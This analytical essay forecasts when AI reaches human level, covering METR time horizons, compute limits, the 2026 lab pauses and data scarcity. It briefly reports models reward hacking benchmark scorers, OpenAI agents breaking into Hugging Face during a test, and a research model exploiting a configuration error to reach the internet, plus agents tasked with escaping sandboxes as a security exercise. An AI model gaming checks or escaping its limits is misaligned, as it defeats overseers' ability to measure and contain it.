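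Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. In January METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, and the measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The same version of GPT-4 scored 35% lower on the new set, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. The 89-day figure also covers the shortest period and the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for it, so it is the weakest of the three as a basis for a forecast.

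Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 24 hours by September, four months gives 40 hours, and 89 days gives about 62 hours. Astra's horizon of "about a work week" matches the four-month figure almost exactly. The match is partly luck, because that is a round number and METR had changed its tasks again in between. Still, it suggests that growth in 2026 was much faster than the long-run average and somewhat slower than an 89-day doubling time implies.

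### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a second trend. It jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of each model, so Epoch can place old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

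Forecasters have a rule of thumb for interpreting points on the index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate, both close to METR's own recent figures. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from the models that METR tested.

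The speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Progress has accelerated more for Anthropic's models than for the rest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If METR is right and the acceleration continues, the dates below are too late.

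Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi believes the acceleration is real, but accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that training compute did not cause it.

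### Working out the dates

We get a date from a horizon by counting how many times it must double to reach a given task length, then multiplying by the doubling time. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 times to reach a work-month and 7.4 times to reach a work-year. The table also includes tasks of ten work-years and a forty-year career.

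| Task length | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | March 2029 | April 2030 | July 2033 |

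Starting from Astra changes the date little. A work-year is 5.6 doublings above 40 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches it in May 2028.

On the same trend, a model that succeeds at 80% of year-long projects arrives nearly a year after one that succeeds at half of them. METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, although Naam puts it at 4 hours. From the lower figure, a horizon of one work-year is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that takes about 37 months, until June 2029.

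Small changes in the pace also move the date by months. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon, from 12 hours, takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about November 2027 rather than July 2028. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, perhaps because compute grows more slowly, the horizon reaches it in the middle of 2029. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can't grow as quickly.

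### How reliable is the line?

METR has the least data about the long tasks that these forecasts depend on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. No task in the set took more than 30 hours, which is far less than a work-month or a work-year. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates too.

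With so few long tasks, the results depend heavily on how METR analyses them. In March 2026 it corrected its formula by removing a term that wrongly penalised steep curves. The term had exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models by making the curves shallower, and removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counted only private tasks, whose contents are not online. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

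Another adjustment allows for errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are especially likely to be overestimates. A rough correction for this lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks.

METR also found that better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower. Without them, it dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

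These corrections would make the trend less steep, because METR found that errors in task length made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. If every model's horizon were halved instead, each date would be only one doubling, or about four months, later. Opus 4.6 has twelve times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of a little over three months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is about five months, and the date for a work-year horizon moves from early 2028 to the middle of 2029.

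Models also sometimes cheat by getting the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. Their decisions can change the measured horizon a good deal because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If they rejected enough passes to lower Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 40%, with similar reductions at other lengths, its horizon would fall from 12 hours to about six.

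### From benchmark tasks to real jobs

Even a perfect measurement of METR's tasks would be weak evidence about how models would perform in most jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result, whereas real jobs often involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the code might need far less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

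METR has looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different starting points. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) notes that much of this data is less robust than METR's own. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model's horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon for software, that work is ten doublings behind, which is more than three years at four months per doubling.

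OpenAI has published data on how often its agents complete real research tasks at the company. In March 2026, they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, those rates had risen to 46% and 35%. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs and serves models.

Fitting METR's formula to those four success rates gives a 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in the autumn. That horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones. The fit uses only two points for each date, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they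 gave to agents as the models improved. If they began to hand over harder ones, real progress was faster than estimated here.

Naam focuses on the 80% horizon and concludes that the famous charts mislead people about both AI's current abilities and its future growth. He adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible tasks and also gets 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes from similar Google data. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, whereas forecasters had expected them to be up to ten times as long.

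A 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or 20 months if real work improves as fast as the benchmark. Naam's evidence that it improves more slowly therefore matters more than the gap. On the rough fit above, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's work would reach a work-year around the end of 2030. This is more than two years later than on the benchmark's trend of doubling every four months, but still within the ten years to which Amodei gives a 90% probability. The 80% horizon has grown so little that extrapolating it would give no useful date.

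Newsroom America describes another weakness in the November results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that nobody can check automatically, and AI researchers need that kind of judgment to decide what to work on.

### Where on the line is human level?

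There is still a good case for extrapolating. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made it in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because it still made mistakes to people who, early in the Covid pandemic, saw few cases and ignored how fast the number was growing. He extended METR's trend to predict that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February, at least on METR's tasks.

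joelbkr writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people start out suspicious of straight trend lines, but come to trust them after noticing that the lines predict the future better than their own guesses. METR found that an exponential curve fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

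Schrittwieser correctly predicted the length of tasks that models would complete on METR's measure, but nobody has shown what task length corresponds to human-level AI. None of the leaders' definitions includes one. A work-year is a popular threshold because a model that could finish a year-long research project alone sounds like a substitute for a researcher. That threshold could be too strict, since companies split year-long projects into shorter pieces and a model might do the same. It could also be too lenient, because people who work on a project for a year learn things that a newcomer with good instructions doesn't know.

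Forecasts vary widely with the assumed threshold. The post on METR's January data gives a median of three years to AGI. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* calls human-level AI between the mid-2030s and 2040 a reasonable reading of METR's earlier chart. A mid-2035 date requires a threshold of about a hundred work-years if task length starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months. Few people would define human level that way, but the chart gives no reason to prefer a threshold of one work-year.

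The length of the task chosen as the threshold has a fairly small effect on the date. Raising it from a work-year to a forty-year career multiplies it by 40, but with a four-month doubling time, the date moves only from July 2028 to April 2030. The larger difficulty is that human-level AI may require abilities that METR's time horizon doesn't measure. A model could reach a horizon of a century on software tasks with automatic tests and still be unable to choose a good research question.

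Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index is a true scale of ability. On a true scale, each extra unit would represent the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Lewis observes that if hours of horizon worked this way, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it, since it added more than six hours to a horizon of about five. Epoch's index shows modest, steady progress over the same period. Each measure is useful for predicting its own next values, but the remaining distance to human level can look long or short depending on which one we use.

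Some forecasters reply that software is enough, because AI that could do AI research would soon develop the missing abilities. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects that this "is no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument", since it relies on AI improving itself.

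## Could shortages, shocks or deliberate pauses slow progress?

Every date worked out from METR's chart assumes that whatever has driven the trend will keep growing. Much of that is compute, which has grown exponentially for years but can't do so forever. Money, electricity and chips are all limited, a war could destroy chip factories, and in 2026 the labs began deliberately pausing their own training. Slower growth in compute could delay human-level AI by years, whereas the pauses so far have probably delayed progress by days or weeks.

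### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a shortage of compute would do to time horizons. They start from two assumptions. The first is that an AI model's horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where C is the compute that goes into training it and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a lab reach the same result with half the compute, A has doubled. The second assumption is about how A grows:

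dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, and λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when the lab spends more. The constant b reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger b is, the more each improvement slows later ones.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the extra experiments and the growing difficulty soon balance, and algorithms improve at λ/b times the rate at which experimental compute grows. If they improved any faster, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for, and progress would fall back. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experimental compute rise together, which gives

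growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/b is the indirect effect of more experiments. They infer that ε is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025.

So if compute growth halves, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, horizon growth halves too. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every fourteen.

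They tested whether ε is constant on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute, and correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute nearly triples the horizon.

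This is decent support for one step of the argument, but it comes from only two model families. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains seem to tail off for the largest models. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's staff and compute both grew exponentially over the same years, so we can't tell which of them caused the steady rise in the horizon.

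Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. If the gains from compute tail off, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon slips by seven years instead of two.

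The delay depends on how many doublings remain when the slowdown begins. Milestones that models reach before 2028 aren't delayed, and each doubling needed after that adds to the delay. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to the trend before the slowdown. Both of its inputs have risen since it was made, as OpenAI has raised its spending plans and horizons now double about every four months rather than every seven.

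The table below applies the same rule to the faster trend. It starts from the horizons of early 2026 and assumes that compute growth halves in January 2028, after which the horizons double every eight months.

| Milestone | If the trend continues | If compute growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | May 2027 | May 2027 | None |
| Work-year, 50% success | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
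| Work-year, 80% success | June 2029 | November 2030 | 17 months |
| Forty-year career, 50% success | April 2030 | August 2032 | 28 months |

These delays are serious, but they would still leave all four milestones well within ten years.

The calculation also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more hardware. If the model also counts human researchers, halving compute growth at OpenAI would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour can grow much faster.

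Recent data suggest this omission already matters. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help, which doesn't fit a rule in which only faster compute growth can speed up progress. If AI's help doubled the pace while slower compute growth halved it, and the two effects multiplied, the trend would hardly change. This is probably too hopeful, since AIs doing research need the same scarce chips as everything else.

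### Money, electricity and chips

In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a rough forecast of the industry's compute. He thought AI companies were building data centres that year that would draw 10 to 15 gigawatts of electricity, and that the figure was roughly tripling annually. That would mean 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 to $15 billion a year.

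He worked these figures out in his head, but they show how much money and power annual tripling would require. The 2028 figure would cost $1 to $1.5 trillion a year. The 300 gigawatts of data centres in 2029 would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year and use more than half as much electricity as the United States now uses on average. Two more years of tripling would bring the total to 2,700 gigawatts in 2031, at $27 to $40 trillion a year. Patel estimates that wages worldwide total around $50 trillion a year.

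So the yearly tripling of compute has to end by the early 2030s, even if AI succeeds. Amodei accepts that the size of the economy will eventually limit compute. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but not to anything near the growth rate of compute. If compute then grew by 20% a year instead of tripling, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to two years under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, although cheaper chips would make the slowdown less severe.

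This limit comes after the dates that most lab leaders give. On the four-month trend, the horizon would reach ten work-years in August 2029, while compute could still be tripling. The limit matters much more if human-level AI needs another decade of progress at today's pace, because the world probably can't pay for that.

Money may run short sooner. In Amodei's slowest plausible case, AI revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and reaches trillions only by 2030. But 100 gigawatts would cost at least $1 trillion in 2028, so investors would have to cover most of that for a year or two. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was the largest on record and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At Amodei's prices, that pays for five to eight gigawatts for one year. If revenue follows his slow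 case, compute will probably stop tripling before 2029.

Even a lab with unlimited money could not buy unlimited compute. Amodei said that nobody could order $10 trillion worth for the middle of 2027, because "there isn't that much in the world". Building a data centre takes a year or two, and larger ones may take longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, argue that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute. Long lead times also give some warning of a slowdown. The labs have already had to order most of the compute they will use in 2027, so a shortage of money that year would mainly affect their compute in 2028 or 2029.

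A lab short of chips could use a larger share of them for training, but this doesn't gain much. Amodei gave the example of raising the share from 50% to 70%, which makes the training run 1.4 times as large. With ε at 0.45, the horizon grows by about 17%, which is less than a month of progress at the current pace, and the lab can't keep raising the share.

### War and financial collapse

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Amodei's main example of a shock that could upset his forecast was an invasion that destroyed its chip factories. He told Patel that one could construct "a 5% world where things get delayed for ten years" through such an event or turmoil inside several companies. That 5% is half of the 10% chance he gives of missing his ten-year forecast.

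Amodei's 5% covers shocks that would make his ten-year forecast wrong, which is not the same as the chance of war. If powerful AI was otherwise due in 2029, a blockade that delayed it by two years wouldn't make that forecast wrong, so the 5% need not include it. But the delay would make a forecast of 2028 or 2029 wrong. Anyone who uses the 5% to judge these shorter forecasts will therefore underestimate the risk, because a shock that delays AI by at least two years must be more likely than one that delays it by ten.

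Losing the factories wouldn't stop progress immediately, because labs would still have the chips they already owned. In the equation for A, algorithms keep improving when experimental compute stays constant, but more and more slowly, because ideas become harder to find and nobody can run more experiments to compensate. Replacement factories would take years to build. The slowdown would be severe and might last most of a decade, which is roughly what Amodei describes.

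A fairly small disappointment could start a collapse in investment, because a lab has to order data centres a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. Amodei described a lab that expects revenue of $1 trillion and buys that much compute for the year. If only $800 billion comes in, he said, no force on earth could save the lab from bankruptcy. He said a lab would also go bankrupt if it bought compute on the assumption that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in mid-2027 and it arrived a year later. Anthropic says this risk is why it orders less compute than its own forecasts might justify.

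A short delay in capabilities could cause a much longer delay in compute. If models improve a year later than planned, some labs may fail and frighten investors away from the rest, leaving nobody able to pay for the next round of data centres. Existing data centres would remain, because surviving companies could buy them cheaply, but compute would stop growing or grow much more slowly. The equations would then apply as they do to a chip shortage.

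Investors showed few signs of pulling back at the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years up to 2025, although Amodei expected that growth to slow. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares briefly fell below their offer price of $83 in the week after the listing. They then rose by about 7% on the day Anthropic announced it was delaying a training run. That rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day and index funds had to buy them regardless.

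### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two labs to pause. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. It also had early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

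The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company didn't announce it until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

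If the horizon doubles every four months, the pauses of two weeks and 11 days add up to about a fifth of a doubling. If OpenAI had made no progress during those 25 days, its horizon at the end of the year would be about 13% shorter than without the pauses. The real loss was probably smaller, since the August pause didn't cover all research. METR's measurements aren't precise enough to detect a difference of that size.

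Anthropic's delay was longer and, by its own account, voluntary. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei stressed no incident had prompted the decision. In what Amodei calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

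Stopping all progress for six weeks would delay it by about a third of a doubling. But most of Anthropic's research continued. Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research went on and would make up for part, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. That could slow progress beyond January, since presumably not all of them will move back.

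The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the net effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days from the six-week pause in pre-training, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is probably so short because a run that starts later can use better algorithms, and the lab can use the pause to give its existing models more reinforcement learning. The 14-day wait causes a longer delay because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic's rule stayed in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which is closer to most definitions of AGI, by about four weeks.

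These numbers come from a forecasting model with many uncertain inputs, and Lifland gives wide ranges around them. Still, they show why Amodei can reasonably call six weeks "very substantial" even if a pause that long hardly changes when somebody builds human-level AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him pointing out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, Anthropic could lose its lead by pausing for six weeks.

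Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. It also found that Anthropic had told investors about a postponement of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the article accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The company has since agreed to let METR's evaluators work inside it, which could make later pauses easier to check.

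Delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay the training of its successors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The labs gave up revenue, but their researchers could still use such models internally to build the next ones. UNN reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Restricting internal use is more likely to slow progress, because it takes away AI help that now speeds up research.

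### Could a slowdown last for years?

Amodei wants a much longer delay than any lab has tried. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer and that labs must improve its capabilities more slowly. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them.

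If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-year delay would mean six fewer doublings, leaving the horizon at one sixty-fourth of what it would otherwise have been on the same date. A model with a work-year horizon would arrive in mid-2030 instead of mid-2028. Such a delay is as long as many of those that a compute shortage would cause. It would push Hassabis's latest forecast from 2028 or 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

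But Amodei's proposals would not produce a delay that long by themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access to each lab. It would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen this period substantially. Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

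Repeated waits of up to 90 days delay progress by only a few months in total because research continues during each wait. The lab still has its previous model, which is almost as good, so each time it loses only the new model's improvement over the old one. The total delay would be longer if each new model sped up research much more than the last one did.

Another of Amodei's proposals would go further and let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. How much this slowed progress would depend on how often officials used the power. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people would take effect only after AI had passed human level, so they would do little to delay human-level AI.

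Many people doubt a long slowdown could hold. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says competition will keep the labs going and China may go ahead if America stops (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thinks people who expect to control the speed of AI are deluding themselves. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also noted in September that some kinds of coordination between labs would be legally difficult without government support.

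Chinese competition limits how much an American slowdown could delay human-level AI. Amodei says that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If US labs stopped for two years while Chinese labs carried on at the same pace, Chinese labs would reach human-level AI first, only 6 to 12 months later than US labs would have. The delay might be somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to copy, and because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

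Lifland concludes that a slowdown of many years, which he thinks safety requires, probably needs an agreement between the United States and China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei also wants an understanding with China, but he would keep the export controls and would not stop development during the talks. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit how fast anyone can train a model.

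## Could present methods stop short of human level?

Shortages and pauses would delay human-level AI, but progress could resume once labs had more chips or permission to use them. A plateau would be worse, because more chips would no longer help. Progress could plateau if human-written text ran out or scaling stopped working for some unknown reason. It could also plateau if the skills that models learn on checkable tasks didn't carry over to other work, if models never learned on the job as people do, or if the approach lacked an idea that nobody has had yet. The most serious risk is probably that skills from checkable tasks won't carry over, partly because labs are relying on such tasks to get around the shortage of text.

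### Running out of human-written text

Pre-training works best when the amount of text grows along with the model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that language models' training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Tokens are the pieces into which a model breaks text, each about 0.8 of an English word long. The researchers expected labs to have used all of this text by some date between 2026 and 2032. Even three times as much text would last only about 13 months longer if datasets kept growing 2.7-fold a year.

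When the text runs out depends more on how labs train. For a given amount of training compute, a lab gets the best model by using about 20 tokens for each adjustable value in the network. If every lab did this, the text would last until about 2028. But smaller models cost less to run, so labs often "overtrain", using more text on a network with fewer values. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 if labs overtrained fivefold, and only until 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-value version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

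Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out, because a lab could keep making its models larger and train them on the same text. Epoch AI calculates that this would add as much progress as a hundredfold increase in compute normally does before the gains level off. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so that amounts to about three years of normal progress.

An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that labs would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little drop in performance, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold.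 In 2023 Amodei still saw a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling, according to *Will we run out of data?*. A year later he told Fridman that such a halt was possible but that he would bet against it.

His main reason was synthetic data, which models generate themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and it surpassed human players without seeing any human games. Language models can do something similar with mathematics. They attempt a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the successful attempts become training material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Images, video and audio could also enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, although it is unclear whether models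 would learn as much from them. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of data is unlikely to stop the growth of training before 2030.

This is convincing for subjects in which a computer can check the result. A program can always determine who won a game of Go, but there is no comparable test of whether a model's essay is good. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. In other areas, training a model on its own output may reinforce its mistakes.

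Data can also be scarce for a particular skill. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) doubted that models would soon learn to operate a computer reliably, because there is no huge public record of people's screens and clicks. Models have still improved quickly at this. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's score on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary programs, had risen from roughly 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

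### If scaling simply stopped working

The past cases of numerical instability that Amodei described to Fridman show how hard it would be to tell whether a plateau was a limit of the method. Training makes an enormous number of small adjustments to a network's values, which the computer stores with limited precision. In a very large network, rounding errors can build up or some values can grow out of control, and further training then achieves little. On a chart this looks the same as a limit of the method until somebody finds the fault and progress resumes.

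A flat curve at one lab is weak evidence of a plateau, because some past flat curves turned out to have fixable causes. But those cases are only weak evidence that every flat curve has a fixable cause, since nobody can tell a fault from a true limit until they have found the fault.

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that if a much bigger model turned out no better and no change of architecture helped, he would suspect that the problem was the goal of predicting the next word. If a model is equally bad at predicting every token of a computer program, and one token in a thousand decides whether the program works, halving the error on the decisive tokens lowers the average error by 0.05%. Reducing the error on all the other tokens by only 0.05% lowers the average just as much. Training could therefore mostly teach the model to make code look right.

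RL largely resolves this worry for programming, because the score depends on whether the whole program works. But RL is also the remedy that Amodei proposed, so labs have already used it. The only other options he has suggested, if RL also stopped bringing gains, are a new architecture or a better way of adjusting the network.

In 2025 Epoch AI found little public evidence that the relation between training compute and next-word prediction had broken down. But labs publish few of these measurements, and a company might see a break months before anyone outside heard about it.

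### Do skills transfer to tasks that nobody can check?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, explains that nobody has to show a model how to reach an answer if a program can check it. A program can test a code patch, but no program can grade a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars in the same way.

Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that labs can't verify. They might master everything they can verify, and many of those skills might generalise, but he told Patel it could still be that "we don't fully color in the other side of the box". Patel objected that people are good at both kinds of work, so a model that truly generalised wouldn't need so much emphasis on verification.

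Researchers have begun to measure this transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had learned mathematics through RL with models that had learned it by imitating worked solutions. The RL models also did well on tasks outside mathematics, although their RL training covered only mathematics. The models trained by imitation often lost abilities they had before.

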